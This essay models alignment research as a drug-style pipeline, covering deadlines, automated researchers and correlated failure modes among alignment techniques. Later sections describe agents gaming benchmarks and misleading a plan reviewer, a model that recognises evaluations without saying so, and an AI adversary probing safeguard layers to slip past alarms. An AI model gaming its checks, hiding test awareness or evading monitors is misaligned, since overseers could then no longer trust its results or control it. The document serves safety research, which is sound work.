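Neither study shows that the companies were right to stop, since some of the abandoned drugs might have worked. Krieger estimates that there would have been 5.1% fewer Phase 2 terminations without this learning, and that it redirected more than $2 billion.

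Krieger also warns that learning can reduce variety. A company that joins a crowded field gets free information from its rivals, so it can try a weaker project and drop it early. Projects with an above-average number of same-target rivals had a 24% higher termination rate, which is consistent with this. Each company may gain from entering a crowded field while the industry tests too few kinds of drug, so he suggests subsidies for unusual lines of research.

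### When one candidate helps another

A result can also improve the other candidates, not just change the planner's estimate of them. The appendix to *Rival Signals and Project Selection* cites a finding by Neuberger and colleagues that a drug has a 65% chance of approval for a second use if its first use succeeded, compared with 8.5% if the company terminated the first. Much of this gap must reflect the quality of the drug, but a company that has taken a drug to approval also knows more about its dose and side effects.

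In *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment*, Frankel, Krieger and colleagues (2025) looked for such help between different drugs by linking each candidate to later, chemically similar ones. Novel candidates were less likely to win approval than incremental ones but more likely to inspire later drugs that succeeded. A planner who ranks candidates only by their own chance of success will therefore undervalue the novel ones.

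Help of this kind can outweigh the bad news in a failure if researchers find out why the candidate failed. Suppose 11 candidates facing the all-or-nothing obstacle have all failed. Another 11 of the same kind have only a 7% chance of producing a success. If the researchers identify the obstacle and design 11 candidates that avoid it, each has a 20% chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 91%. Even if they manage this only half the time and otherwise repeat the old approach, the two waves together have a 72% chance of success. That is slightly better than including a second, unrelated kind of candidate from the start, but researchers must wait for the first wave's results before starting the second.

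## Applying the model to alignment research agendas

Nobody appears to have published pass rates or durations for the stages of alignment research, so every input to a pipeline model of the field is a judgement. The model can still show which judgements matter most. In the running example, the time each candidate takes matters more than the number of candidates, because a solution has to arrive before a deadline.

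### Candidates, stages and available data

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained AI model, is too broad to be a candidate because no single test could show that it had failed. A candidate should be a particular technique paired with a specific claim, much as a drug is paired with a disease. For example, the claim could be that a certain training method stops a model from deceiving its users under pressure. An agenda can then contain several candidates that all rely on its assumptions.

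The three stages of the running example can describe a technique's path from a stated idea to use in training. A frontier model is one of the most capable at the time (illustrative):

| Stage | Starts with | Gate | Mean duration | Transition probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A stated idea | It works on small models | 1 year | 0.5 |
| 2 | A result on small models | It works on a frontier model while testers try to break it | 2 years | 0.4 |
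| 3 | A result on a frontier model | A developer uses it in training, and it works there | 3 years | 0.5 |

The last gate has two conditions because developers often adopt techniques that help without solving the problem. If adoption alone were enough, the pipeline would already have produced several successes.

The overall success probability of 10% is as much a guess as the rest. If it were 1%, 22 independent candidates would have a 20% chance of at least one success instead of 90%.

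Real techniques don't always go through the stages in order. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, so the method was in practical use on a frontier model the same year it was published, though for inspection rather than training. A modeller would have to give such tools a different final gate or count them as parts of a solution.

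Some data on durations come from Anthropic, which publishes safety goals with target dates and its confidence in meeting them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 to build an internal system for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The system had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's public reward programme combined. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027 and finished in October 2026, after seven and a half months instead of ten and a half.

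This is one project, and it concerns misuse by people rather than a model's own behaviour. But a few dozen such records, with percentages instead of "moderate confidence", would let a planner estimate durations and check how good the forecasts are. The records would have to include failures. Lists of alignment agendas seldom record why researchers dropped one or whether it continued under another name, so most agendas that disappear would look like the drug projects that "fell silent".

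### A deadline that may come first

For alignment, the deadline is the date when somebody deploys an AI system that existing methods cannot make safe and that nobody can withdraw. Nobody knows when that will be, but if it arrives at a constant rate of 15% a year, the chance that it hasn't arrived after t years is e^(−0.15t), and the average wait is 1/0.15 ≈ 6.7 years.

If a laboratory starts 22 candidates now and the stage durations are fixed, any success comes at the end of year 6. The chance of at least one success is 90%, and the chance that the deadline has not arrived by then is e^(−0.9), or 41%. The chance of a success in time is 0.90 × 0.41, or 37%. A planner who used only the average deadline of 6.7 years would have estimated 90%, because year 6 ends before then.

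No number of candidates can raise the chance above 41%, but shorter stages can (illustrative):

| New candidates | Durations of 1, 2 and 3 years | Durations halved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 42% |
| 22 | 37% | 57% |
| 44 | 40% | 63% |
| Any number | At most 41% | At most 64% |

Going from 22 candidates to 44 raises the portfolio's chance of success by less than four percentage points, while halving the durations raises it by 21. Better candidates wouldn't help much either: if each of the 22 had a 20% chance of success instead of 10%, the portfolio's chance would rise only to 40%.

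Candidates that are already well advanced become much more valuable. One that has passed the second gate has three years to go and a 50% chance of success, so its chance of succeeding in time is 0.5 × e^(−0.45), or 32%. With two such candidates, the chance that at least one succeeds in time is 48%, which is higher than with 22 new candidates.

The result also depends on how much the durations vary, because a fast success can meet a deadline that an average one would miss. Dividing each stage into four exponential steps raises the 37% to about 44%, and using a single exponential duration for each stage raises it to 52%. The 52% figure is too optimistic because it includes candidates that finish implausibly fast.

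### Whether more agendas save time

Some alignment researchers doubt that adding people to the field brings a solution much closer. They observe that the leading researchers rarely work together, and that each newcomer with a strong idea starts a new agenda. Assistants might double the speed of one agenda, but ten times as many people won't finish it in a tenth of the time. In the simplest version of this argument, every agenda would eventually succeed, but only after 30 years of work, so ten agendas pursued in parallel would take exactly as long as one to produce a solution.

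The usual reply is that agendas differ in length, and a wide search may find a short one. How much this helps depends on how short an agenda can be. The table compares three assumptions with the same average of 30 years, using the 15% deadline and supposing that every agenda works in the end (illustrative):

| Time an agenda takes | Average first success with 10 agendas | In time with 1 agenda | In time with 10 agendas |
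| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly 30 years | 30 years | 1% | 1% |
| Anywhere from 10 to 50 years, equally likely | 13.6 years | 4% | 14% |
| Exponential | 3 years | 18% | 69% |

In the exponential case, ten agendas are as good as one agenda that moves ten times as fast. This case also implies that one in ten agendas with an expected time of 30 years finishes within about three years. Some people have used the exponential case to argue that the worry is mistaken, but if conceptual work needs at least a decade, the middle row is more accurate and the pessimists are mostly right about timing.

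The case against a wide search is weaker if most agendas fail. There is then a second reason to search widely, which is that nobody knows which agendas will work until someone has tried them. If each 30-year agenda had an independent 10% chance of working, starting 22 instead of one would raise the chance of eventual success from 10% to 90%, although it would not bring the date forward.

Researchers who start later may also see a better path because others have explored the dead ends. Early failures are therefore useful, but waiting for them adds serial time. With the 15% deadline, each year of waiting reduces the promising candidates' chance of succeeding in time by a relative 14%.

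The same dispute arises when a funder decides whether to start new agendas or add staff to existing ones. Suppose there are enough people to staff 22 candidates, or 11 with twice the staff each. If doubling the staff halves the total time from 6 years to 3, the 11 candidates have a 44% chance of a success in time, compared with 37% for the 22. If it reduces the total only to 4.5 years, the 11 have a 35% chance, and the wider portfolio is better. The two options are equal at about 4.2 years, so the smaller portfolio is better if doubling a team cuts the time by at least 30%.

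### How much of the work is done

Another approach counts person-years instead of candidates. An informal estimate from early 2026 puts two centuries of work on steam engine safety at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, and all rocketry up to and including the Apollo programme at about 3.5 million. On the same basis, AI safety had used 3,600 to 27,000 person-years, with a middle value of 10,000.

The next step in the estimate is a guess that the field has done about 10% of the necessary work, or perhaps 20% if the more routine checking and engineering are excluded. With the middle value, this implies a total of 50,000 to 100,000 person-years, more than steam engine safety took but far less than Apollo. The estimate also allows that alignment may resemble P versus NP, a computer science problem where progress depends on a new idea and extra staff may not help.

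If the field keeps growing by about 20% a year, the total work done will be 2.5 times as large in five years. That would raise the share of the work completed from 10% to 25%, or from 20% to 50%, depending on the starting estimate. With growth of 50% a year from now on, the share would reach 40% or 80%. The estimate assumes that human-level AI is probably at least five years away, and implies that the field is not on course to finish in time.

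The same assumptions give a finishing date, which can be compared with the 15% deadline (illustrative):

| Share done now | Yearly growth | Years to finish | Chance of finishing in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 20% | 12.6 | 15% |
| 10% | 50% | 7.5 | 32% |
| 20% | 20% | 8.8 | 27% |
| 20% | 50% | 5.7 | 43% |

These inputs are very uncertain. Language models produced the person-year counts, and their figures for AI safety differed several-fold. The 10% is a gut feeling. The calculation also treats all person-years as interchangeable, the opposite of the assumption behind the 30-year agendas. If much of the remaining work has to happen in sequence, faster hiring will help less than the table suggests.

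### What automated researchers could change

Research groups can now do more research by using AI agents as well as by hiring. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tests whether AI agents can find training methods that correct ten known faults in AI models, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false). All ten faults have public benchmarks, so the agents could measure their progress.

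For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods and tested each by training a small model with it for about 30 minutes. The agents shared results and continued for up to 48 hours, producing roughly 150 scored methods per fault. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

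Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, allowing each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was unequal because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. However, the agents cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training.

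For faults like these, the first stage of the pipeline now takes days instead of a year. In the running example, removing that year raises the chance of a success in time from 37% to 43%. Even if the agents supplied thousands of independent candidates, the chance could not exceed 47%, because the two later stages still take five years. Shortening the last stage from three years to one would raise the chance more, from 37% to 49%.

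The agents' methods are also far from independent. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. A planner should count 150 such methods as a few candidates, each tried in many versions.

Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on harder faults. Some may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so a single test could take longer than the agents' whole search did. Other faults have no benchmark yet. The team therefore worries that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

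An estimate of how much automation speeds up alignment research is of little use without an estimate of how much it brings the deadline forward. If automation halves the duration of every stage in the pipeline and doubles the rate at which the deadline arrives, the chance of a success in time stays at 37%. If it doubles that rate but shortens the stages by only a quarter, the chance falls to 23%.

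### Interpretability and shorter projects

A research group that takes a near deadline seriously should prefer projects that finish soon. With the 15% deadline, a success after 18 months has an 80% chance of arriving in time, compared with 41% after six years and 22% after ten. An 18-month project with a 5% chance of success is therefore about as good as a six-year project with a 10% chance, if both would be equally useful.

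Two leading interpretability teams have moved in this direction. Anthropic's team long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has turned to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

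Lindsey gives several reasons, including a growing need to find out why models have misbehaved. Another is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Monitors that read only a model's words may therefore miss more, so tools that inspect its internal activity are more urgent.

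The original agenda has not necessarily failed. A team can leave an agenda because the deadline has moved closer, even if the agenda's chance of eventual success is unchanged, and others may carry it on. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the outlook for explaining networks in detail is far better than he had feared. He says researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he calls this a working hypothesis. If a modeller had asked these researchers for the transition probability of detailed interpretability, their answers would probably have differed widely.

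The shorter projects also have smaller goals. A tool that catches some misbehaviour within 18 months is valuable, but it doesn't achieve the original agenda's goal. A planner who puts both in one portfolio has to decide whether the tool counts as a solution, part of a solution, or a way to push back the deadline.

### When one success is not enough

The at-least-one probability assumes that any single success would solve the problem. That is reasonable for vaccines against one disease but may not be for alignment, because a technique that stops a model from deceiving people may not stop it from following malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

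Suppose there are three separate problems, each needs its own solution, and candidates succeed independently. For a 90% chance of solving all three, the chance for each has to be the cube root of 0.9, or 96.5%. This takes 32 candidates per problem, or 96 in all. If the laboratory instead divides its original 22 candidates among the three problems, its chance of solving all of them is only 15% (illustrative):

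| What is required | Chance with 22 candidates in total | Candidates for a 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one success | 90% | 22 |
| Any two successes | 66% | 38 |
| One success on each of three problems | 15% | 96 |
| One success on each of ten problems | Below 0.1% | 440 |

The second row applies if no single method is enough but any two together are. Many researchers expect something like this, with several imperfect methods each catching some of what the others miss. The combination works less well if the methods miss the same problems.

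Solving several problems also takes longer, because the work is complete only when the last problem has its first success. If stage durations are exponentially distributed, 22 candidates for a single problem have a 74% chance of solving it by year 6. With 32 candidates for each of three problems, the chance of solving all three by then is 63%, even though both portfolios have the same chance of eventual success.

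Correcting one fault can also make another worse, as Chen and colleagues note, so in the trial on Opus 4.8 they rejected any method that significantly worsened any of the ten faults. This extra gate, which candidates for a single problem don't face, lowers each candidate's transition probability.

However, one method might solve all three problems, in which case the planner needs only one success. The required portfolio therefore ranges from 22 to 96 candidates, depending on whether the alignment problems need separate solutions, which the pipeline model cannot determine.

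### Techniques that pass without working

The model so far assumes that every candidate that passes the last gate works. But tests can be wrong, and a larger portfolio makes at least one false success more likely. If each candidate that starts has a 5% chance of passing every gate without working, the chance of at least one false success among 22 candidates is 1 − 0.95²², or 68%.

In the running example, 10% of candidates are real successes and 5% are false ones, so a third of the apparent successes are false. A laboratory that adopts the first apparent success therefore has a 65% chance of getting a technique that works, a 32% chance of getting one that doesn't, and a 3% chance of getting nothing. The portfolio still has a 90% chance of containing a real success, but the laboratory may stop before finding it.

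The problem is worse when real successes are rare. If 2% of candidates work and another 5% pass the tests without working, five out of seven apparent successes are false. A wide search among unlikely candidates therefore needs stricter tests than a search among promising ones.

Searching through many versions of a method also creates false successes. If 150 methods were equally good and only random noise separated their scores, the top scorer would appear about 2.6 standard deviations better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their agents' best scores. For their tests on larger models, they used the unseen benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then checked the chosen method with an automated audit they hadn't used to choose it.

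Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others it imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the 39 produced a method that they reported. The 2.4% is not a false-pass rate, because it includes cheating that gained nothing and omits any that the monitor missed. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could manipulate the tests themselves.

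A further test can be worth a considerable delay. Suppose one more test catches four out of five false successes and passes all the real ones. The chance that there is an apparent success and that the first one works then rises from 65% to 84%. With fixed durations and the 15% deadline, the chance of having a working technique in time is 26% without the test and 29% with a test that takes a year. The test would be worth up to about 1.7 years of delay, and more if adopting a false solution is worse than having none.

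This holds only if the extra test can catch what the earlier ones missed. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass any number of tests it recognises. An extra test that the model recognises would remove no false successes, and the year it took would lower the chance of having a working technique in time from 26% to 23%.

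## How far alignment agendas fail together

The estimate that 22 alignment candidates have a 90% chance of at least one success assumes that they fail independently. This seems unlikely, because most of them train the same kind of neural network with the same kind of feedback. There is no record of past agendas from which to estimate a correlation, so a planner has to consider which agendas rely on the same assumptions.

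### Two routes to the same goal

In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, the alignment researcher explained why he was more optimistic than many of his colleagues. He described several "saving throws", or last chances to escape harm: there may be no serious problem, developers may cope with one by trial and error, researchers may solve it on paper in advance, or people may decline to build AI that would destroy what they value. He put the loss from failing at alignment at about 10% of the future's expected value, but said his numbers were made up.

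He also said that the saving throws are correlated, because incompetent people are more likely both to leave the problem unsolved and to fail to coordinate. As an illustration, four independent saving throws that each work with probability 0.44 would all fail about 10% of the time. If the probability is instead 0.24 in an incompetent world and 0.64 in a competent one, and the two worlds are equally likely, all four fail 17.5% of the time.

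People discussing the interview online reduced the idea to two routes. Suppose researchers have a 30% chance of solving the theoretical problem cleanly, and developers have a 30% chance of getting by without a solution. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. But both are more likely to work if alignment turns out to be easy, so the true figure might be about 40%.

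That drop implies a strong correlation of 0.52 between the two routes, since both would have to work together 20% of the time instead of 9%. For example, there could be a 45% chance that alignment is easy, in which case each route independently works two thirds of the time, and otherwise neither works. A third route of the same kind would then raise the chance that at least one works to only 43%, and no number of routes could raise it above 45%.

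The same discussion points out that partial successes can add up. An incomplete theory might be enough if developers are also fairly good at improvising. Suppose there are two routes, each with an independent 30% chance of full success and a further 30% chance of partial success. If two partial successes are enough, the overall chance of success rises from 51% to 60%. Correlation can also help when the conditions that make one safeguard fail make another more likely to hold. For example, people too incompetent to align a powerful AI may also be too incompetent to build one.

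### Seven techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examine the shared assumptions technique by technique. They start from defence in depth, the engineering principle of using several safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail together.

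A failure mode, in their definition, is a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of not providing safety. They leave out conditions that matter for only one family of techniques and consider seven that could affect many:

| Failure mode | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Safety tax | Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of the technique, usually a less capable system |
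| Capability jump | AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly |
| Early deception | Models start pretending to be aligned early in their training |
| Collusion | AI systems cooperate against the people using them to check each other |
| Emergent misalignment | Narrow training, for example on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas |
| Hard evaluation | Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it |
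| Bad generalisation | Good behaviour in training turns into dangerous behaviour elsewhere |

Three of the seven techniques train a model on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. In RLAIF, an AI gives some or all of the ratings, based on written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will learn what the supervisor meant and not copy its mistakes.

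In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AIs to do, trains a new AI on the combined result, and repeats the process. Representation engineering finds patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own.

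Dung and Mai give these verdicts, where "yes" means that the technique is prone to the failure mode:

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Bad generalisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
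| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The verdicts are based on argument and, where available, published results. RLHF is vulnerable to a capability jump because people cannot rate work far beyond their own abilities, but not to collusion, because the ratings come from people. RLAIF is also vulnerable to a jump, because nobody has shown that it works when the AI giving feedback is much weaker than the one being trained. Representation engineering could fail if a model becomes deceptive early, because developers apply it only after the model has acquired its abilities. Scientist AI avoids deception because it has no goals to hide, but it would probably be much less capable than ordinary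 models, so developers would have a strong reason not to use it.

Dung and Mai do not judge debate and weak-to-strong training by quite the same standard. They rule out early deception as a failure mode of debate, partly because a successful debate could expose a deceptive model. They still count deception as a failure mode of weak-to-strong training, although they note that good enough feedback might prevent it there too.

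### Conclusions and discrepancies

Dung and Mai conclude that RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training share almost all their failure modes, so relying on them alone is very risky. They consider Scientist AI and iterated amplification promising but too costly for private companies in a race, and suggest that publicly funded projects pursue them. They also recommend trying to combine debate with representation engineering, and studying how models generalise from alignment training, since bad generalisation threatens every technique except Scientist AI.

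More generally, they advise funders to favour techniques that fail in different conditions from the leading ones, even when other techniques fail less often. They describe the analysis as exploratory and expect others to revise it.

Some revision is already necessary because the table and the text disagree in three places. In the table, iterated amplification is not prone to early deception or collusion, but in the text Dung and Mai write that AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both. They repeat the point about deception in their discussion, listing only debate and Scientist AI as exceptions. For Scientist AI, the table has "unclear" under capability jump, but in the text they conclude that it is a failure mode, because a very capable system might develop goals or people might misuse it.

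The third case is representation engineering. Both the table and the main text list it as prone to bad generalisation, because training on a model's internal patterns may teach the model to hide deception better. The discussion, however, lists early deception as its only failure mode. The table is probably right, because the main text gives an argument for including bad generalisation and the discussion gives none for leaving it out.

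### The table as a probability model

Suppose each failure mode holds with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and a technique works only if none of its failure modes hold. A technique with k failure modes then works with probability 0.7ᵏ. With the unclear entries left out, the table gives these results (illustrative):

| Technique | Failure modes | Chance of working |
| --- | --- | --- |
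| RLAIF, weak-to-strong | 6 each | 12% each |
| RLHF, debate | 5 each | 17% each |
| Representation engineering, iterated amplification | 2 each | 49% each |
| Scientist AI | 1 | 70% |

If the seven techniques failed independently with these chances, all of them would fail 4.2% of the time. With shared failure modes, the figure is 13.8%.

The calculation starts with Scientist AI, which works unless developers refuse to pay the safety tax. If they refuse, iterated amplification fails as well, and the other techniques need models to generalise safely, which has a probability of 0.7. They also need one of two things. Either there is no early deception, so representation engineering works, or debate's other four failure modes are all absent, which has a probability of 0.7⁴ = 0.24. The chance of at least one of these is 1 − 0.3 × 0.76 = 0.772, so the chance that everything fails is

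0.3 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.772) = 0.138.

RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have all of RLHF's failure modes plus collusion, so in this model they never work when RLHF fails. The chance that at least one of the three works is 17%, the same as for RLHF alone. It would be 35% if they failed independently. RLHF has both of representation engineering's failure modes, and iterated amplification shares Scientist AI's only failure mode. The portfolio would therefore have the same 86% chance of success with only Scientist AI, representation engineering and debate.

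Iterated amplification is almost three times as likely as debate to work on its own. But adding it to a portfolio of Scientist AI and representation engineering doesn't raise the portfolio's chance of success, while adding debate raises it by 1.5 percentage points. This supports the advice to favour techniques that fail differently.

Combining debate with representation engineering looks less promising in the model. Dung and Mai write that the pair prevents almost all the failure modes, which is true if only one holds at a time. If each of the seven has a probability of 0.3, two or more hold 67% of the time, and some combinations, such as deception and collusion, defeat both techniques. The pair works 54% of the time, compared with 49% for representation engineering alone. If early deception turns out to be a failure mode for debate too, adding debate brings no gain.

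The two techniques could do better if using one made the other more reliable. Dung and Mai hope that debate during training would stop deception from developing, which would remove one of representation engineering's two weaknesses. If each technique fully made up for the other's weaknesses, the pair would fail only under bad generalisation and would work 70% of the time.

#### Different probabilities and disputed entries

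Changing the probability of each failure mode changes both the risk and the importance of correlation (illustrative):

| Probability of each failure mode | All seven fail | If they were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 0.013% |
| 0.2 | 5.9% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 13.8% | 4.2% |
| 0.5 | 36.7% | 25.6% |

Assuming that failure modes are independent understates the risk about a hundredfold when each one is unlikely, but by less than a third when each is 50% likely. People who think each failure mode is unlikely therefore have more reason to worry about correlation.

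The disputed entries matter about as much as the probabilities. Here each failure mode again has a probability of 0.3, and "text" means following the main text on iterated amplification and Scientist AI (illustrative):

| Verdicts used | All seven fail | If they were independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Table, unclear entries left out | 13.8% | 4.2% |
| Table, unclear entries count as failure modes | 26.0% | 9.8% |
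| Text, unclear entries left out | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| Text, unclear entries count as failure modes | 33.5% | 14.6% |

Most of the increase comes from Scientist AI, which has only one weakness in the first version. Without it, the chance that every technique fails rises from 13.8% to 35%, and no combination of the other six techniques can work more than 70% of the time. The portfolio therefore depends heavily on Scientist AI, which is still mostly a proposal.

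The safety tax is the one weakness this agenda certainly has. Its probability is also higher than 0.3 if Dung and Mai are right that private companies will probably not pay it. If that probability alone is raised to 0.9, the chance that all the agendas fail rises to 41%.

The failure modes may be correlated, just as the two routes both depend on alignment being easy. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each failure mode has a probability of 0.1 if it is easy and 0.5 if it is hard. The average probability is still 0.3, but all seven techniques fail 19% of the time instead of 13.8%.

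The model assumes that a failure mode always defeats the techniques vulnerable to it, while Dung and Mai's definition requires only a non-negligible chance of failure. Suppose each failure mode is twice as likely to hold but independently defeats each vulnerable technique only half the time. Each technique's chance of working is unchanged, but the chance that all seven fail drops to 7%. RLAIF and weak-to-strong training then raise the chance of success above that of RLHF alone, because they sometimes work when a failure mode defeats RLHF.

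### Research failures and safeguard failures

Dung and Mai mainly consider safeguards that run at the same time, while a research funder wants to know whether any agenda will produce a usable technique before the deadline. The same formula applies to both questions, but the correlations can be very different. Two agendas may both end because a funder withdraws or neither team can get access to a frontier model, even if their finished techniques would have failed in quite different conditions. Conversely, RLHF and RLAIF both succeeded as research, but a model that became deceptive early could defeat both.

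The seven failure modes differ in when they would show up in the pipeline. A high safety tax stops a technique at the last gate of the running example, where a developer has to adopt it. Hard evaluation could show up in earlier tests if researchers include tasks that are difficult to judge. Early deception might not show up until a technique has passed every gate, so a funder could count several successes that later fail together.

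Safeguards also have to meet much stricter targets than research portfolios. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and a shared cause with a probability of 0.1% would defeat them all, the chance that all ten fail is at least 0.1%. That is about ten million times the chance if they failed independently. The same 0.1% obstacle would barely affect a research portfolio that aims for a 90% chance of success.

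Techniques that run together must also be compatible. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering fit the way developers build models now. Debate and iterated amplification, as Dung and Mai describe them, assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, and Scientist AI needs a different design altogether. The three techniques behind the 86% figure may therefore never protect the same system. They could still be worth developing as alternatives, and Dung and Mai suggest keeping some methods in reserve in case the current ones stop working.

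### An adversary that looks for the gaps

Ordinary safety engineering treats most failures as accidents. An AI trying to evade its safeguards could search for a situation in which all of them fail, even if such situations rarely arise by chance. Some critics conclude that studying correlations measured without an adversary is pointless.

*When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) makes a more limited version of the argument. An intelligent attacker can probe every layer and target its weakest point, so a capable enough attacker may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort. For example, no amount of consumer antivirus software and firewalls would keep out a state's hackers. OscarD would prefer one strong safety argument that people can check step by step, though he accepts that such arguments are hard to find and may contain an unnoticed flaw.

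Even without an adversary, a modest correlation between failures can make one strong layer better than two weaker ones. If two layers fail independently, each 10% of the time, they are as good as a single layer that fails 1% of the time. At a correlation of 0.2, both fail 2.8% of the time.

One reply to the objection is that, if the developers were careful, the AI would not know exactly which safeguards it faces and could not find out without setting off an alarm. Some safeguards also limit what the AI can do, which makes it less able to attack the others.

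How much this helps depends on what the AI learns from a failed attempt. Suppose there are five layers, and each attempt has a 10% chance of getting past any one of them. An AI that learns only whether the whole attack worked needs 100,000 attempts on average. One that can work on each layer separately needs about 50 (illustrative):

| Chance that a failed attempt raises an alarm | Gets through before an alarm, whole attack only | Gets through before an alarm, layer by layer |
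| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 4% |
| 50% | 0.002% | 0.02% |

Good alarms therefore make several weak layers useful even against a patient adversary, which would otherwise always get through. The calculation assumes that somebody acts on the first alarm and that the AI has no other source of information. The second assumption is doubtful because researchers publish their safety techniques and models learn from published text. Developers can keep particular tests and monitoring rules secret, but it is harder to hide them from AI agents that help design them.

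The reply also works better for monitoring than for training. A model trained with RLHF, for example, can generalise badly without information about how the other safeguards work.

Dung and Mai's table partly covers the adversary, since two of its columns are early deception and collusion. In the simple model with the unclear entries left out, all seven techniques fail together 9% of the time without early deception and 25% of the time with it. If deceptive AIs also collude, debate fails too, and the figure is 30%. The table omits an AI that deliberately brings about other failure modes, which would make their probabilities depend on each other.

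### Correlated errors in automated research

Using AI agents to do alignment research could add another shared cause of failure. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that such research could produce a convincing but badly wrong case for deploying a dangerous system, even if the agents are not attempting sabotage.

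In one imagined scenario, each AI model in a series helps assess the next. The research produces an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Individual studies may be wrong, but even if every study is sound, the estimate can be wrong if whoever combines them misjudges how correlated their uncertainties are.

In one example, ten papers each provide evidence that the next model is safe. If they all rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave, the risk is much higher than with ten independent pieces of evidence.

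As an illustration, suppose a model is equally likely to be scheming or safe at the start. Each paper's test gives a reassuring result 80% of the time for a safe model and 40% of the time for a scheming one. After ten independent reassuring results, the chance that the model is scheming is 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the theory behind all the tests is wrong, in which case a scheming model passes each test as often as a safe one. The same ten results then leave a 17% chance that the model is scheming.

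Another ten papers based on the same theory would leave the chance at 17%, but one paper with an equally good test that doesn't depend on the theory would reduce it to 9%. If researchers could instead reduce the initial doubt about the theory from 20% to 5%, the original ten papers would leave the chance at about 5%.

Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of shared error. The agents have the same weights and training data, the human reviewers have the same biases, and the studies use the same assumptions and methods. Human research also has the last two problems, but Bowkis and colleagues expect automated research to be worse. Agents produce far more papers, which gives reviewers less time for each and more connections to trace. Training on human approval also tends to leave the errors that people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes a person would not think to look for, such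 as giving a test file a name from which the model can infer that it is being tested.

This argument doesn't include a measurement of how correlated the errors are. The agents in the ten-fault experiment by Chen and colleagues used similar methods, which offers some indirect support, though similar methods can contain different errors.

Checking pairs of papers for shared errors may not be enough because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, a group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them do. Suppose each of three papers has a 50% chance of being wrong, and the number of wrong papers is always odd. Any two papers are then independent, but all three are wrong 25% of the time instead of 12.5%. The pattern of shared errors can also change suddenly, for example if a new model learns to interfere with its own training and every paper that had ruled this out fails at once.

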